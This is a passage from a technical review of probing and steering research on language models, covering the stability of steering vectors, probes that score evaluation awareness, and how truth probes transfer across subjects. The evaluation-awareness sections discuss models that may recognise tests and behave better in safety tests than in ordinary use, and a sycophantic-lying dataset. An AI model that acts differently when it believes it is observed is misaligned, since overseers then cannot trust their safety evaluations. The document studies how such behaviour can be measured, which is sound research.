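The dataset ranked 34th has an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so many of its small subsets gave vectors pointing roughly the opposite way from the full-data vector. The answer letters are a likely cause. Each difference contains either "A minus B" or "B minus A" as well as the behaviour. These letter differences cancel when both letters match the behaviour equally often, but a subset of ten may contain seven examples of one kind.

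Changing the training prompt removes this instability. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt. Some had no answer appended and instead used an instruction or five worked examples to encourage the behaviour in one version of the prompt and discourage it in the other. The table shows the effects they report over all 36 datasets.

| Added to the question | Convergence, lowest to highest dataset | Average effect | Moved the wrong way |
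|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.19–0.91 | 1.30 | 33.2% |
| Instruction | 0.96–1.00 | 0.91 | 29.2% |
| Examples | 0.88–0.99 | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Instruction and answer | 0.68–0.92 | 1.05 | 37.4% |
| Examples and answer | 0.41–0.93 | 0.63 | 42.9% |
| Instruction and examples | 0.86–0.99 | 0.99 | 29.9% |
| All three | 0.70–0.93 | 0.58 | 42.8% |

When the prompts use only an instruction, a handful of pairs gives nearly the same vector as the full data in every dataset, including the one ranked 34th. This is expected, because every positive prompt in a dataset begins with the same instruction and every negative prompt with its opposite, so much of each difference may reflect the wording of those two instructions. Despite their stability, these vectors shifted the model the wrong way on 29.2% of questions and had a smaller average effect than the less stable vectors made from appended answers. Braun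 notes that the test questions may favour the appended-answer vectors, because the questions have the same format as the prompts used to make them.

The average cosine between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the questions were the same. Two vectors for the same behaviour can therefore be almost perpendicular even if both are reproducible. Vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which Braun takes as evidence that steerability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour.

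### The best probe and the best steering direction

Probe accuracy could not have distinguished the steerable datasets either. Braun trained a logistic probe on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset, and it separated them with hardly any overlap even in the nine least steerable datasets. This separation is expected, because Braun measured it on the training examples, which are fewer than the activation dimensions. But separation along the steering vector itself, measured as the distance between the class means divided by the spread within each class, did correlate significantly with all three measures of steering success.

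The finding by Sadeghi and Becker that the best probe is not the best steering direction comes from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used two main concepts:

- For truthfulness, they measured how far steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer to a question and the best false one.
- For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

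The side effect was measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 Wikipedia sentences. It was held constant, so a longer vector has no advantage, unlike in Braun's experiments.

The table gives the constant c in their family of directions as a multiple of the average within-class variance per coordinate. The larger c is, the closer the direction is to the mean difference. The last two columns compare how well the model is steered by the direction at c = 1, which is near the best probe in most cases, and by the mean difference.

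| Concept and model | Best c for probing | Best c for steering | Effect at c = 1, original texts | Effect at c = 1, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

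The best c was higher for steering than for probing in all six cases. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, it was higher for steering in 59 of 60 combinations.

In the original sentiment test, the directions came from up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompt as well, the direction at c = 1 steered only 22 to 54% as well as the mean difference. An intermediate direction had beaten the mean difference by 27 to 56% on the original texts, but with matched texts this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. Gemma's 1.30 for truthfulness mostly reflects a weaker mean difference, whose effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt.

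A simple calculation predicts most of these results. If only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the output, then

relative effect = (strength relative to the mean difference) × (cosine with the mean difference)

The directions near the probing optimum had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and at the fixed level of side effect they could be applied at 1.3 to 1.5 times the mean difference's strength. Across the 14 directions tested for each concept and model, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. A probe direction at such an angle would steer weakly even if refitting the probe always gave exactly the same direction. But Sadeghi and Becker computed each direction only once, so some of the weakness could still be due to sampling error in the probe.

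Probing and steering directions differed less for a third concept, questions the model cannot answer. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering toward "unknown" with the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the change came from the choice of direction.

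Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. The mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 transfers this was a smaller share than the probe kept. The 12 transfers involve only three models. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

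### RAPTOR's steering test

Gao and colleagues steered with directions from RAPTOR, their ridge-logistic probe, and report a success rate of 1.000 in all eight settings. The settings cover factual statements, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, each in both directions. Success means the probe's own probability for the concept is at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from it.

The same probe also sets the steering strength. If g is the probe's current score and g* the score for the target probability, the strength is

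α = (g* − g) / ‖w‖

Adding α times the unit-length direction raises the probe's score by α‖w‖, which takes it exactly to g* (9.21 for a probability of 0.9999). The success rate of 1.000 follows from this arithmetic and would be the same for a probe trained on random labels. It shows that adding the direction controls the probe's score, but it isn't evidence about the text.

The median steering strength was between 3.6 and 12.4 depending on the setting, but the largest was 249. Gao and colleagues print one example per setting, and some are odd. When they steered toward hate speech, the model wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." When they steered away from truth, it wrote a sentence about the Eiffel Tower being 330 feet taller when Paris isn't humid. One example per setting isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but the hate speech example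 shows that a probe score can be at its target while the model writes the opposite kind of text.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the probe's score does not guarantee good text, and they also ran a blinded comparison of RAPTOR with Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which averages over many probes. They used each method to steer the sentiment of continuations to 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds per prompt. A language model discarded invalid outputs and rated the rest, and it was not told which method had produced each text. In the cases where all outputs were valid, RAPTOR's texts expressed the target sentiment more strongly than GCS's, with comparable quality and naturalness.

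GCS's directions are more stable than RAPTOR's on average, so greater stability did not bring stronger steering here. But the comparison covers only one concept and excludes invalid outputs, which may include the worst failures. The strength rule may also have favoured RAPTOR. It divides by the length of the weight vector, so a probe with smaller weights steers more strongly, and a ridge penalty makes weights smaller. Comparing the methods at equal side effect, along with the mean difference and a random direction, would show how much the direction itself contributes.

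For steering, stability mainly determines how well a test of one vector predicts the behaviour of a vector refitted on another sample. If separate samples give nearly the same vector, one test also shows how a refitted vector will behave, including the inputs on which it has the opposite of the intended effect. Otherwise, each refitted vector needs its own test.

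## Evaluation-awareness directions: stable under resampling, changed by the prompt

Braun's vectors for a single behaviour could be almost perpendicular when they came from different types of prompt. Noël studied how prompt wording affects directions for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave better in safety tests than elsewhere. Asking the model whether it is being tested can reveal the test, so several groups have looked for the distinction in its activations and compared the signal's strength across models. Noël found that the directions hardly change when the items are resampled but change a great deal with the wording of the prompts, which also changes the comparisons between models.

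### How researchers score evaluation awareness

The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who applied it to Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ in whether they indicate a test or ordinary use. At every layer, take the mean difference between the two sets of representations.
2. Project every token of 400 other prompts onto this direction and average over the tokens of each prompt. These prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels half of them as testing and half as deployment.
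3. Compute the AUROC at each layer and report the best one.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted 480 directions in this way, one for each of six sets of prompts at each of 80 layers. They chose one for further use from the set of about 200 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

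Two later studies applied the method to models of different sizes and disagreed about how evaluation awareness changes with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness rises with size along a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, with more sizes per family, and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as the models got larger.

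A direction can also rank the two classes in reverse order, so Noël measures the distance from guessing on either side:

score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

A score of 0.2 therefore means that the AUROC at the best layer is 0.7 or 0.3.

### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël wrote six short framing passages that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. One of the evaluation framings describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring. The deployment framings include a private chat, a production service answering requests from an app, and an agent partway through a job. Combining each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs, and Noël computed a direction for each pair in each of ten models from four families. All twelve framings accompany the same task texts, so when two pairs use the same texts, only the framings can make their directions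 differ.

Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the items, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The results were similar when Noël used only the last token's representation (0.9835 and 0.3520), so the difference does not arise merely because the framings contribute many tokens to the average.

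The near-perfect agreement between halves comes largely from the design, as it did with Braun's instruction-only prompts. Each task text appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its influence cancels. Even a direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. The same cosine was only 0.138 for the question pairs that Manek released, which vary in wording. Resampling the items cannot show how much a direction depends on its framings.

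Noël attributes 27.3% of the directions' variance to a part common to all pairs, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. If these shares are treated as expected cosines, two directions have a cosine of about 0.67 when they share only an evaluation framing, 0.59 when they share only a deployment framing, and 0.27 when they share neither. Averaging over all 630 comparisons gives 0.375, which matches the measured value. Two researchers who each write their own evaluation and deployment framings should therefore expect a cosine closer to 0.27 than to 0.37.

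### Opposite trends with model size

Noël's main analysis covers four models in the Qwen 2.5 family. The table shows their scores for three pairs, which all use the monitored trial as the evaluation framing and differ only in the deployment framing. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
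|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranges from −0.988 to +0.939; 21 values are positive and 15 are negative. We would expect a range this wide if size had no consistent effect on the score in this family, because a correlation based on four models is very imprecise. If the scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and the highest and lowest of 36 independent values would average about +0.95 and −0.95.

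A second analysis shows that the trend with model size depends on the framing pair. Noël split the 400 scoring prompts into halves 20 times and calculated each pair's trend on both halves. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after the Spearman–Brown correction. A researcher who used only one pair could therefore find much the same trend again on new scoring prompts and wrongly conclude that it was a property of the models.

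### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël measured how much the framings matter using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological testing. Exam scores vary because students differ in ability, because some questions are harder than others, and because some students do better on particular questions. This last effect, an interaction, can change the students' ranking when the questions change. In Noël's study, models take the place of students. The framing pairs and the scoring items are the facets, meaning the conditions of measurement that a researcher could have chosen differently.

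With k framing pairs and n blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking of the models is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

Here σ²ₘ is the variance from stable differences between models, σ²ₘw is the variance from framings affecting models differently, σ²ₘᵢ is the variance from items affecting models differently, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The coefficient is 1 if the ranking would always be the same and 0 if the ranking reflects nothing stable about the models. Researchers conventionally aim for 0.80. The formula leaves out the effect of a framing that raises every model's score equally, because that doesn't change the ranking. *Medical education assessment*, an introduction to the theory, explains that a second coefficient, Φ, includes such effects and suits claims about the level of a score.

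In the four Qwen models, differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance in the score. With one framing pair and one sample of items, as in the published studies, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014. With an unlimited number of items, Eρ² would rise only to 0.021, which implies that σ²ₘw is about 47 times σ²ₘ. Adding items does not reduce σ²ₘw. With unlimited framing pairs and the study's own items, Eρ² would approach 0.541. The remaining error, about 0.85 times σ²ₘ, comes from the items. By these figures, Eρ² would be about 0.15 with ten framing pairs and about 0.43 with a hundred.

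Therefore, no number of framing pairs would reach a reliability of 0.80 with these models and items. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102, but the four models' averages over all framings span only 0.023. Part of the low reliability comes from comparing models that hardly differ on this measure, just as an exam ranks students unreliably when they all have nearly the same ability.

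Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, leads to a similar conclusion without a variance model. It equals 1 if all 36 pairs rank the four models identically, and here it was 0.066. In simulations of the same design with real differences between models, the median W was 0.740.

Noël gives no confidence interval for the 0.8%, and an estimate of variation between four models will be imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the theory to safety benchmarks with five models and reports a reliability of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) notes that a variance share is hard to interpret without knowing what the same calculation gives for data with the same number of models and no instrument effect.

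### Other model families and other framings

Noël later repeated the analysis on Qwen3 and on OLMo-2, a family from another developer. The reliabilities in the table are for one framing pair and one sample of items. Noël recalculated them the same way for each family, which lowered the figure for Qwen 2.5 from 0.018 to 0.012.

| Family | Models | Correlation with size, range | Positive correlations | Share of variance due to models | Reliability |
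|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In all three families, the interaction between framing and model accounts for more variance than the models do, and the correlation is positive in some cases and negative in others. But the magnitudes vary widely between families. In OLMo-2, the score rises for five out of six framing pairs, and Noël calculates that ten pairs would raise the reliability to 0.80. The 0.8% from Qwen 2.5 therefore shouldn't be applied to evaluation-awareness scores in general.

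The results also depend on which framings Noël wrote. Noël deliberately varied the six framings of each kind, so they are not a random sample of what researchers would write, and more similar ones would probably have produced a smaller interaction. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs, but this is weak evidence because that range covers 96% of all possible correlations. In a more natural example, Chaudhary and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation), and the developer's default gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

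Results also depend on the details of the calculation. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in which layers they included, whether they dropped tokens that contain only spaces, whether they shortened long prompts, and similar choices. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source in that analysis. During the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

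### Vocabulary and shuffled labels

A probe's high score is evidence of evaluation awareness only if telling the prompts apart requires recognizing a test. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, the testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier only on counts of 725 words, and it separated the two kinds of prompts in held-out data with an AUROC of 0.993. It associated words such as "choices" and "would" with testing and words such as "write" and "message" with deployment. Nguyen and colleagues' controls for length and special characters did not account for this difference in vocabulary.

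The word classifier learned from the dataset's own labels, which the evaluation-awareness directions never see, so the 0.993 is not a baseline that those directions should have beaten. It does show that any direction related to the format or source of a prompt can score well. Even a random direction captures some of the difference. If δ is the difference between the class means and Σ the within-class covariance, the expected squared separation along a random direction, in standard deviations, is about

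‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

Noël calculated that this should give an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and measured 0.599. Choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further.

Noël therefore adapted the control tasks from part-of-speech probing to find out what a direction scores when its labels mean nothing. The procedure keeps Manek's prompts and method but randomly reverses the sign of each pair's difference:

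d = (1/n) ∑ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1 at random

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the representations of the two answers to question i. The random signs rarely balance exactly, so a direction built with them keeps a small part of the real contrast, which may raise its score slightly.

Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the published results, so Noël tested both on four Qwen 2.5 models. The average score with shuffled signs, which serves as the control, was 70% to 116% of the published score and exceeded it in two of the eight cases. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.211 is two standard deviations above the control with one layout (0.148) and practically equal to it with the other (0.206). Three of the four models scored two standard deviations above the control with one layout, but none did so with both.

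A meaningful direction can also fail this test, because the control already scores so high. The same problem affects directions for refusal, since the harmful and harmless requests researchers use to find them were just as easy to separate by word counts. Noël compared directions for evaluation awareness and refusal with their shuffled controls in 11 combinations of model and concept. The direction scored more than two standard deviations above the control in only three of them.

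### The best layer

Manek's main finding is that the position of the highest-scoring layer varies with model size and family. In Qwen 2.5, this layer was 96 to 97% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2 to 3% of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion. It also moved earlier in the larger Gemma 2 models, while in the two Llama models it was in the middle. Manek suggests that larger models may recognise a test early on from the overall context, but cautions that probes cannot establish this.

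Many layers have almost the same AUROC, so a small change in the data can change which layer is best. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer ranged over 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the most extreme. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged over more than a third. Noël concludes that picking the best layer this way cannot establish a shift in depth.

The shift that Manek reports in Qwen 2.5 covers more than 90% of the network, far more than the median movement under resampling, so sampling error may not explain all of it. A single best layer per model isn't enough to show whether it does. Noël recommends reporting how often each layer is best when the items are resampled. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 35 models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found the best layer at a median depth of 46%.

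### The scaling result

The correlation between score and model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models remained nearly as strong in Noël's reanalysis. Taking the best of many layers inflates every score, and Noël estimated this inflation at 30% of the reported score in the median model. But the inflation hardly depends on model size, so subtracting it lowers the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561.

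This correction does not address the choice of framing. Noël could not run the shuffled-label control on these models because that required the original prompt pairs and new runs of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Two of the released score files behind the published results store layers and items in the opposite order from the others, and the sign of the published relationship with size depends on the order used. Noël takes no position on which order is correct and has contacted the researchers.

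Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models out of their main analysis because scores in that family did not rise with size, and they suspected that the models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek tested for this by asking models to complete the beginnings of the scoring prompts and by measuring how well they predicted the text. Neither test indicated memorisation. Noël observes that contamination should raise a model's score with any framing. Among the four Qwen 2.5 models, the small ones outscored the large ones with exactly half of the framing pairs. This shows that the prompts can produce the pattern that led to the exclusion, though it does not rule out contamination.

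Behavioural tests give some independent evidence that evaluation awareness increases modestly with model size. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests, and the AUROC rose by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning changed the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. But how well a model judged transcripts was unrelated to how well a probe separated tests from ordinary use in its activations (rank correlation −0.11), so the behavioural trend cannot validate the probe scores.

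### Rewriting the prompts under test

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. The usual comparison sets benchmark questions against conversational requests, so format and purpose change together. Devbunova added users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions. Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as conversational test prompts. The table shows how often logistic probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as evaluation.

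| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | Users' requests | Users' requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and users' requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual data responded almost entirely to format. A more formal tone without the benchmark layout had practically no effect. Training a second probe on all four kinds of prompt solved the problem on held-out prompts, but these came from the same four sources as the training prompts. The second probe may therefore have learned to recognise the sources. Only conversational tests from a new source could show whether it had learned the purpose of a prompt.

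Nayan and colleagues found probes to be more robust. They trained logistic probes on the original prompts of the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, even though the rewriting lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. The signal therefore does not depend on the exact wording of the scored prompts. But a rewritten multiple-choice question can keep much of its vocabulary and structure, so the result is compatible with Noël's word counts. The result also does not test Noël's main claim, which is about the prompts used to define the direction.

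### Predicting recognition prompt by prompt

All these scores rely on labels for where a prompt came from, but a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created labels for whether the model believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put § in its answer whenever it believes this, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. When the instructions stated that no evaluation was under way, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset.

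They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded just before the model began its reasoning, using four mean-difference directions, each computed on the original model from a different set of evaluation and deployment prompts. Their median AUROCs over four datasets ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, close to chance. One direction reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A direction from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested had a higher median, 0.661.

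The direction that scored 0.931 on the reasoning problems still worked for steering. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers without steering, 40.8% with steering toward evaluation and 0.2% with steering toward deployment. One possible explanation is that the direction represents an explicit announcement of a test, since telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate to 94.3%. Without such an announcement, the symbol mostly followed cues such as a multiple-choice format, and a prompt can announce a test without containing those cues.

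## Truth directions across subject areas: measuring agreement under dataset shift

Noël's directions changed with the wording of the prompts even though the task texts stayed the same. With truth probes, the subject matter often changes as well. For example, a probe trained on geography may have to judge statements about medicine. If a language model had a single direction for truth, a probe trained on any subject could find it and then detect falsehoods on subjects without labelled data. Marks and Tegmark's probes often transferred between datasets of simple statements, but later researchers disagree about how general such directions are.

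### Nearly perpendicular probes on seven tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A language model marked the answers right or wrong. For each dataset, the researchers trained a ridge-logistic probe to predict the mark from the representation at the end of the answer. The main results come from the 3,584-dimensional last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B.

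Probes transferred well between three datasets of factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between these and datasets on biology or mathematics. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5. Pairs with a higher cosine similarity tended to lose less AUROC in transfer, but the correlation was only 0.59 (R² = 0.35).

Azizian and colleagues then tried several ways of getting a probe to work on a new task:

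- They trained one probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh.
- They looked for the best weighted sum of the six other probes, using labels from the seventh dataset to set the weights. This also fell short.
- They replaced the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks, which did no better than the linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

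Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but the probes for most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of the coordinates they used. They conclude that language models have several geometries of truth, which cannot be reconciled. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise finds nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks and uses them to explain why probes fail to transfer.

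The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. A cosine of 0.4 is far from perpendicular in 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.013. Azizian and colleagues also don't report the cosine between two probes fitted on separate halves of the same dataset, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is sampling error. A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven specialised probes, and so did the plain sum of those seven. They interpret the sum's success as a sign that the probes are perpendicular and so hardly interfere with one another, but it also means that a single direction can predict correctness fairly well on all seven tasks.

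Failed transfer is a serious practical problem in either case. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers that a probe accepts on a new task below 30%. With the ordinary threshold, this share averaged 34% and was 69% or more in a fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the right answers, down from 52%.

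### Five types of truth and two types of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work everywhere to some that work in one domain only. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts about Frodo or Peter Pan) and ethical. They added two datasets in which lying depends on the situation:

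- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science question. A user who claims expertise then asks it again and endorses a particular answer. It counts as a lie if the model gives up its original answer for the user's. In the honest examples, the user endorses the answer the model had already given.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement now violates what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie.

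In Llama 3.3 70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe.

Because of how the expectation-inverted lying examples are labelled, a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank them backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked honesty in Ying and colleagues' sense would have an AUROC near 1. The probes' AUROC of 0.55 suggests that they track neither consistently. In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it ranked their examples backwards more often than not.

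### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe's failure to transfer does not rule out a shared direction. Training finds the direction that best separates the classes in its own dataset, and that direction may be mostly specific to the dataset even when a more general one exists.

Suppose truth affects three features of a representation. Feature G separates true from false statements in both geography and medicine, with class means 1 standard deviation apart. Feature A separates them only in geography and feature B only in medicine, each by 4 standard deviations. The noise in the three features is independent. Fisher's discriminant, with unlimited balanced data, then gives these results:

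| Probe | Weights on G, A, B | AUROC, geography | AUROC, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on geography | 1, 4, 0 | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| Trained on medicine | 1, 0, 4 | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Trained on both | 1, 2, 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shared feature only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Specific features only | 0, 1, 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two single-subject probes barely transfer and have a cosine similarity of 0.06, even though the subjects share feature G. Successful joint training does not prove that a shared feature exists either. The last probe in the table works on both subjects without using G, because it adds two features that each work on only one subject.

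Ying and colleagues' joint probe shows that one direction can separate true from false in all their datasets, which is what they mean by a general direction. It doesn't show that the model computes truth in one place. They suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones. That would also fit their steering test, where the general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers and most specific ones improved it.

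Ying and colleagues also searched for directions that work across all the datasets and for directions that work on only one. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the representations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate depending on the dataset, and the next four, all perpendicular to it and to each other, also worked well across datasets. After removing these and the directions shared by several datasets, they could still train probes that were accurate on one dataset and close to chance on the rest. Two truth probes can therefore have a cosine of 0 and both be general, so a low cosine is poor evidence that two datasets have nothing in common.

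### Negation and the choice of layer

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" was close to 0, meaning they nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. The same kind of probe handled negated statements well in the middle layers.

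An earlier study by Bürger and colleagues explained such reversals with two directions, a general truth direction and one that flips when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each accounts for. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounts for about 0.38 and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer used in the earlier study, each accounts for about 0.33, and in deeper layers the general direction dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition between layers rather than a fixed property of the model.

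Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the task. Probes for simple facts became accurate in the early to middle layers, but probes for arithmetic, or for statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany, became accurate in much later layers. Transfer from simple facts got worse as the number of reasoning steps grew. Comparing two subjects at one fixed layer may therefore show disagreement that would be smaller a few layers later, once the model has computed the harder answers.

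Wording alone can produce a reversed ranking. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's published results with those of classifiers that use only the wording of each statement. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets 0% of "smaller than" statements right, because swapping the word reverses which number pairs make a true statement. On the same transfer, the published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was only 7% accurate, hardly better than the wording classifier, while the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate. Transfer from both kinds of number comparison to Spanish–English translations is much stronger evidence of a general direction, because both models' probes were 97% accurate and the wording classifier was 49% accurate.

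### Weighting the cosine by the new data

The ordinary cosine predicted transfer poorly in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, and Ying and colleagues think that the measure is at fault. They use the covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which equals the correlation between two probes' scores:

M(w, v) = wᵀCv / √(wᵀCw · vᵀCv)

Here w is the probe to be transferred, v is a probe trained on the new dataset, and C is the covariance of the new dataset's representations. Unlike the ordinary cosine, M can change when the two datasets swap roles, because C then comes from the other dataset.

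The weighting matters because activations vary mostly along a few dimensions. In Ying and colleagues' data, the 8,192 dimensions amount to fewer than 100 effective ones. Suppose 100 coordinates have a variance of 1 and the remaining 8,092 have a variance of 0.0001. Two probes have identical weights of length 1 on the first group and perpendicular weights of length 3 on the second. Their ordinary cosine is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, close to the value for complete disagreement. But the second group adds just 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009 to the variance of each probe's scores, so M is 1/1.0009, or 0.999, and the two probes rank new examples almost identically.

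The ordinary cosine between Ying and colleagues' truth probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets. Probes transferred from definitional to empirical truth with an AUROC of 0.99 and from sycophantic lying to definitional truth with an AUROC of 0.60, but the ordinary cosine could not distinguish these two cases. Over all pairs, a linear fit on M predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

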